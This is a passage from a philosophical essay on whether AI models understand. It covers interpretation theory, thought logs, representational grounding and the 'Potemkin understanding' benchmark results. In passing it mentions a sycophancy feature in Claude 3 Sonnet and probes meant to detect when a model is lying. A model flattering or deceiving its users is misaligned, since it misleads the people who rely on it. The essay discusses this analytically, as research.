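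Their best defence is that they want to redesign the concept of understanding so that it can guide trust in AI, not describe how people already use the word. For that purpose, it may not matter what anyone says about calculators. But people also use the concept for other purposes. A teacher asks whether a pupil understands fractions partly to decide what to teach next. When a widow tells a friend that he doesn't understand, she is not usually complaining that he would make poor predictions about grief, so a concept that helps doctors decide when to trust a diagnosis may be no use to her.

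A critic who says that the account measures only reliability still has to say what else understanding requires. If she means a general procedure rather than a collection of tricks, the network that adds on circles has one for its narrow task, and Llama has one for addition, though not for turning totals into months. If she means that a network's internal states must be about something, or that it must have experience, she can accept all of these findings and still deny that it understands. Searle had no objection to useful programs, and he could tell the doctor to trust the diagnosis without believing that the model understood it.

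## Explaining what a system does and grasping what it means

An observer can know everything that caused a model's answer without knowing what the answer means. Suppose researchers could trace every step by which a model reached a diagnosis. They would know why it wrote "preeclampsia" and what it would have written if the patient's blood pressure had been normal. But they might still not know whether any pattern in the network represented a disease or only the words doctors use for it. The model may also not fully grasp a concept if it can explain it correctly but then fails to use it.

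### Causes and meanings

Wilhelm Dilthey, a late nineteenth-century German philosopher, held that we explain nature but understand people. A geologist explains a landslide by heavy rain on loose soil, and asking what the landslide meant would make no sense. A historian who finds a soldier's last letter home has to ask what he meant, and she can't learn that from a chemical analysis of the ink.

The sociologist Max Weber thought that anyone who studies human action needs both to explain it and to grasp its meaning. We can see that a man is chopping wood, but we understand him better once we know whether he does it for wages, for his own stove or to work off his anger. Since all three motives make sense, Weber also wanted evidence of which one had produced the action. In 1958 the philosopher Peter Winch objected that statistical evidence could never finally settle whether an interpretation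 was right. He wrote that someone might know exactly how likely each Chinese word is to occur without understanding Chinese or even knowing that it was a language.

When researchers use interventions to check how they have labeled a feature, they work much as Weber recommended. But Weber knew that the woodcutter had some motive and only had to find out which, while these researchers cannot assume that a pattern in a network is about anything.

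### Interpreting a stranger

In 1960 the philosopher W. V. Quine imagined a linguist who meets speakers of an unknown language. A rabbit runs past, a man says "gavagai", and the linguist writes down "rabbit". But the man might mean the attached parts of a rabbit, which are present wherever a rabbit is. Quine thought that either translation would fit everything the man ever said, as long as the linguist adjusted her translations of other words, such as "same". He concluded that no fact makes either translation the right one.

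In *What Is It That You Don't Understand?*, Demichelis (2024) finds the same problem in neural networks. His example is an image classifier whose training pictures of wolves all had snow in them, so that "wolf" came to stand for snow. This case is easier than Quine's because researchers can show the classifier a wolf on grass and an empty snowfield, and the two readings predict different answers. No picture could settle Quine's kind of question, which is whether "wolf" stands for wolves or for the joined-up parts of wolves.

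An interpreter also has to work out at the same time what a speaker believes and what his words mean. Donald Davidson gave the example of a friend who watches a ketch sail by and says "Look at that handsome yawl." Either he has mistaken one kind of boat for another, or he uses "yawl" for what other people call a ketch. Davidson's advice, known as the principle of charity, was to prefer an interpretation on which the speaker is mostly right about what he can plainly see. If the friend has good eyesight and a clear view, he probably uses the word differently.

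Davidson's interpreter had only behaviour as evidence. In 1974 David Lewis gave his interpreter all the physical facts about a man called Karl, including the state of his brain, and asked how to get from these to Karl's beliefs, desires and meanings. Lewis said that this was not a real-life task. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, points out that for an AI system it nearly is one, because researchers can know almost everything about what the system computes. They still lack a method for getting from those facts to beliefs, desires and meanings.

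We could predict a chess computer's next move by following the electricity through its chips, but it is much easier to assume that it wants to win and knows where the pieces are. Daniel Dennett called this second approach the intentional stance. He thought that if we can use it to predict a system's behaviour reliably and in detail, there is nothing more to the system's having beliefs. Block's conversation machine is a difficult case for this view, because anyone who treated it as Aunt Bertha would predict its answers very well, even though it only looks up what somebody else wrote.

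### What a label adds to the data

One of the features that Anthropic found in Claude 3 Sonnet has the label "sycophancy". As Chalmers describes it, the feature is active when the model is being sycophantic. That record of activity fits at least four descriptions of the pattern:

- It represents the general idea of sycophancy.
- It represents something about the text, namely that one person in it is flattering another.
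- It is a goal, something like "I will be sycophantic".
- It makes the model flatter people but isn't about anything. Two glasses of wine may make a dinner guest flatter her host, but the alcohol in her blood is not about flattery.

Chalmers thinks the last of these is a serious possibility, because someone can be sycophantic without having the concept of sycophancy at all.

Researchers could also have the model read a dry encyclopedia entry on sycophancy, which discusses flattery without flattering anyone. If the pattern became active, that would suggest it represents the general idea. It is harder to tell a goal from a belief in a system that learned to continue text, because if the model represents the speaker as a flatterer, flattery becomes the most likely continuation. Strengthening the pattern would therefore produce more flattery whether it was a belief about the speaker or a goal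 of the model's own. Readers will usually take the label "sycophancy" to mean either the general idea, the belief or the goal, even though it may look like a plain description of the data.

### What a state is for

Some philosophers try to settle what a state is about by asking what it is for. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, apply this approach to language models. On their account, an internal state represents something in the world if:

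1. it carries information about that thing, perhaps through a long chain of causes;
2. evolution, learning or training kept the state because it carried that information.

Some neurons in the brain's visual areas respond to edges. Natural selection favoured them because their activity gives the rest of the brain information about where edges are in front of the eyes. This history explains how a neuron's activity can be wrong. An edge neuron is in error when it fires and there is no edge, because its function is to detect edges. Smoke carries information about fire, but smoke without a fire is not an error, because smoke has no such function.

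A text-only model cannot see, but its training text carries information about things the writers saw. In a 2026 post for the Brains Blog, Coelho Mollo and Millière say that the later stages of training provide the clearest case that models meet the requirement of a history. Developers reward accurate answers, and whether an answer is accurate depends on how the world is. Training therefore keeps states that help the model answer accurately because of the information they carry. Coelho Mollo and Millière also suggest, more tentatively, that learning to predict text may be enough to meet the requirement in orderly domains such as board games.

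On this account, adding a camera or a robot body does not guarantee that a model's states are about the world. Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine that millions of people wear brain implants from birth that record everything they see, hear and do. A network trains on the recordings until it can predict the next few seconds of anyone's life. It would connect the word "football" with the sight of a pitch and the movements of a kick, but like a language model, it would have learned only from records of other people's interactions with the world. One would still have to ask what made its states about footballs. Coelho Mollo and Millière do not claim that a model whose states are about the world understands anything.

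The most serious objection to this kind of theory concerns what training selects for. Philosophers developed the theory to explain animals, which go hungry if their senses mislead them about food. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, argues that the theory loses its force with language models, because training selects them for using language acceptably and their connection to the world belongs to the human raters. Suppose most raters wrongly believe that people can see the Great Wall of China from the Moon. Training will then favour a state that makes the model say so. If that state's job is to track what raters accept, it has done its job even though the sentence is false. This counts as an error only if the state's job was to track the truth, and in this case the training history gives no reason to prefer that description.

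The objection is weaker when the result does not depend on a rater's judgment. For example, a computer can check whether a program runs. Coelho Mollo and Millière also point to recent robots whose training favours internal states that help them choose successful actions. And people learn about quarks and ancient cities from books, so an indirect connection cannot by itself rule out understanding. However, Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that language models are substantially different because they depend on people's words for everything.

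Even if the account is right, it might not support the labels researchers give to features. Coelho Mollo and Millière think a model's unusual training may give its states contents that do not match human concepts. In that case, the label "sycophancy" might be at best a rough translation of what a feature represents.

### A log of a model's thoughts

Knowing which concepts are active in a model is not enough to know what it thinks. Chalmers points out that a system with active concepts of killing and of humans could be representing "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans". A system that believes an earthquake has happened is also very different from one that wants an earthquake to happen.

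He therefore wants researchers to work towards a thought log, a running list of a system's propositional attitudes, which are states such as believing, wanting or supposing that something is so. In his chess example, the log shows that the system aims to win, judges with a probability of 0.8 that moving its queen to f8 will win, and makes that move its goal.

Present methods produce only fragments of such a log. Kevin Meng and colleagues found a part of a language model that was important for recalling that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, and changed it so that the model's output placed the tower in Rome. The model's travel advice for people who wanted to see the tower then included flying to Rome, so the change had affected more than one phrase. But when other researchers gave a model edited in this way a sentence beginning "Rome has a tower called", it did not continue with "the Eiffel Tower".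 We would expect someone who believed the tower was in Rome to think of it, so it is unclear whether the edit had changed a belief or something narrower.

Criticism has already improved some claims about what models believe. Williams and colleagues describe how researchers trained probes to tell true statements from false ones, and one team announced that a model's internal state "knows when it's lying". The philosophers Ben Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann found that existing probes generalised poorly, and argued that a state is not a belief unless the system uses it. Later researchers collected better test statements and altered the model's internal activity to check that it affected the answers. Herrmann and Levinstein now say that a state can be more or less like a belief, depending on how well it meets several conditions.

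The hardest problem for a thought log is deciding which states are beliefs and which are goals. A chess program that moves its queen to f8 may want to win and believe that the move wins, but it would make the same move if it wanted to lose and believed that the move loses. A log with the goal and all the beliefs about winning reversed in this way would still predict the same moves. Evidence from inside the program helps only if we have a theory of what makes a state a belief, and Chalmers admits that nobody has anything close to a complete one. We can ask a person what she wants, but a model's answer is one of the things the log is supposed to check.

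Partial theories can still rule out some interpretations. Chalmers says most of them look at what causes a state, what the state causes, or both. In the chess program, a state that changes whenever a piece moves is a good candidate for a belief about the board, and one that stays the same while steering the program towards checkmate from many positions is a good candidate for a goal. Davidson's principle of charity also counts against the reversed log, because under that reading the program would be wrong about every winning move it found. These tests are harder to apply to a chatbot, which can play a hero in one conversation and a villain in the next. Chalmers notes that a model's answer to many questions depends on how someone asks them.

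Chalmers tries to keep thought logging out of disputes about whether machines have minds. He lets the log include attitudes in a sense so broad that even a thermostat has them, since it represents the temperature as 60 degrees and aims at 70. Someone who doubts that a model understands anything can therefore accept everything in its thought log.

### Concepts that a model can define but not use

GPT-4o failed to complete a poem in a rhyme scheme it had just explained. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, measured how often such failures occur. In 2023, Peter West and colleagues had described a related puzzle they called the generative AI paradox. They found that models could often produce better text or pictures than people, but were worse than people at answering questions about what they had produced.

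Mancoridis and colleagues think a short exam can test a person's understanding because people misunderstand concepts in only a few, systematic ways. Someone who believes that the lines of a haiku have 5, 8 and 5 syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a few questions will reveal the mistake.

To make this precise, they treat an interpretation of a concept as a function f that gives each relevant example a 1 if it is valid and a 0 if it is not. The correct interpretation is f*, and F is the set of interpretations that people might have. A *keystone* is a smallest set of questions S such that

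if f is in F, and f(x) = f*(x) for every x in S, then f = f*.

A person who answers the keystone questions correctly must have the right concept, but a model whose interpretation lies outside F may answer them correctly and still have the concept wrong. Such a model has potemkin understanding.

The researchers used definitions as their keystones. They asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias, such as the haiku and the sunk cost fallacy. Then they gave the models three kinds of task:

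- **Classifying.** The model says whether something is an example of the concept. Economics PhD students wrote the examples for game theory. For psychological biases, behavioural scientists labelled posts by Reddit users who wanted to know whether they were overreacting.
- **Generating.** The model produces an example that meets certain conditions, such as a game in which only one player has a dominant strategy.
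- **Editing.** The model changes something so that it becomes an example or stops being one, perhaps by supplying the missing part of a haiku.

The models defined concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. When a model had defined a concept correctly, it still got 40% of the generating tasks and 40% of the editing tasks wrong. For classifying, the paper reports a rate of 0.55 on a scale where 1 means no better than chance. Guessing would get half of these questions wrong, so the models got about 27.5% wrong. Claude 3.5 Sonnet failed 23% of the generating tasks, while Qwen2-VL failed 62%.

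The researchers also checked whether the models were consistent. They asked each model for an example or a non-example of a concept, and later asked it whether its answer was an example. The model's answers conflicted in about 11% of cases overall, but the rate varied widely between models. GPT-4o contradicted itself in 32% of cases and o3-mini in fewer than 2%.

In another test, models wrote new questions about a concept, answered them and then marked the answers. About 31% of the marks differed from those a model that understood the concept throughout would have given. Mancoridis and colleagues call their figure a lower bound on potemkin understanding, because a model may also mark a wrong answer as right. But a wrong mark can have causes other than misunderstanding. Claude correctly worked out that two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers are third cousins, then did not agree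 with that answer when marking it. It might have misunderstood what third cousins are, or it might just have lost count of the generations. The test is therefore a better measure of the models' inconsistency than of their misunderstanding.

Mancoridis and colleagues acknowledge that one definition is a weak test. They therefore added several classification questions to the keystone, then checked whether a model answered ten more correctly. The longer exams predicted success only slightly better than the definition alone. However, ten correct answers in a row is a strict requirement. A student who gets each question right 90% of the time will get all ten right only about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35).

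The comparison with people is the weakest part of the study. To show that the tasks are not too hard for humans, the researchers give examples of mistakes that nobody who understood the concept would make. The examples are convincing, but they don't show how many mistakes people would make on the full set of tasks. Experts may also disagree about whether a Reddit post shows a particular bias.

Some of the literary failures may occur because models receive text as tokens and not as sounds. A model could know what a haiku is and still miscount the syllables, just as a colour-blind man may know what "red" means and still fail to pick out red socks. This wouldn't explain the mistakes in game theory. The study tested models from 2024 and early 2025, and developers have since released much stronger ones, so the rates it reports may not hold for current systems.

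### Whether people show the same gap

People can also state a principle without being able to use it. In 1990 the physicist Eric Mazur gave his Harvard students a test of simple questions about force. One student asked whether to answer the way Mazur had taught them or the way they usually thought about such things. Mazur found that students could recite Newton's third law, by which two colliding objects push on each other equally hard, and still think that a heavy truck pushes a small car harder than the car pushes the truck.

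Mancoridis and colleagues' claim that people cannot have potemkin understanding is true only because of how they define a keystone. If students can recite Newton's third law without grasping it, then by that definition reciting it is not a keystone. Being able to state a definition is better evidence of understanding for some concepts than for others. Almost everyone who can say what a haiku is can recognise one, but everyday experience gives people wrong ideas about force that persist after a physics course.

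A student's mistake still differs in kind from GPT-4o's. A student who thinks heavier things push harder will say that a truck pushes harder than a car, and a car harder than a bicycle. Her teacher can find the mistake and predict her next answer. GPT-4o denied that the word it had supplied for the poem rhymed, so it was not following a mistaken idea of rhyme.

A correct definition is also weaker evidence of understanding in a model because models get definitions right so often. Suppose that a model can use half of the concepts in the study and defines all of those correctly. To reach the overall figure of 94.2%, it must also define 88.4% of the other half correctly. By the rule for updating odds, a correct definition then multiplies the odds that the model can use a concept by only

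100 ÷ 88.4 ≈ 1.13

An examiner who started with even odds would have learned almost nothing. Students usually learn a concept from examples, so a student who can't use the concept is much less likely to define it well than one who can, unless she has memorised the definition.

According to the abstract of a 2026 talk, *How would we know if a machine "has concepts"?*, current models succeed and fail in patterns unlike those of any natural intelligence, and these patterns may reveal something essential to what we mean by "concept". In people, the abilities to define a thing, recognise it and produce an example usually go together, so we have rarely needed to decide which of them understanding requires. Sometimes, though, a person has one ability without another. Some people who have used zips for years cannot explain how zips work, and we tend to say that they understand them in one way and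 not in another. We could say the same of a model that can define a haiku but not write one.

### Meaning for the system itself

Suppose researchers could trace every cause inside a model, say what each state was for, and keep a complete log of its goals and beliefs. Suppose they also found that the model could use every concept it defined. Some critics would still ask whether any of it meant anything to the model.

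Critics might be asking whether anything is at stake for the system. Cojocariu describes grounding as something living things achieve by dealing with a world that matters to them. A frog starves without flies, whereas a chatbot that gives a wrong answer about flies loses nothing. A complete account of a system could show whether it has needs and acts to meet them, so this question can partly be investigated. But a robot vacuum cleaner returns to its charger when its battery runs low, and few people would say the charger means anything to it. A critic who agrees must think the system also has to care whether it meets its needs.

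If caring means having feelings about what happens, the complete account would not settle whether a model cares. Chalmers thinks conscious states would be harder to log than thoughts, since researchers might first need a theory of consciousness. Without one, the log could show that the model has the goal of comforting a widow, and even a concept of grief, but not whether anything matters to it.

Lewis's interpreter could likewise know the state of every cell in Karl's brain and still find no proof there that Karl's words meant something to him. The interpreter doesn't need such proof, because Lewis let him use whatever we know about persons in general. Part of the disagreement about language models is whether that knowledge applies to them.
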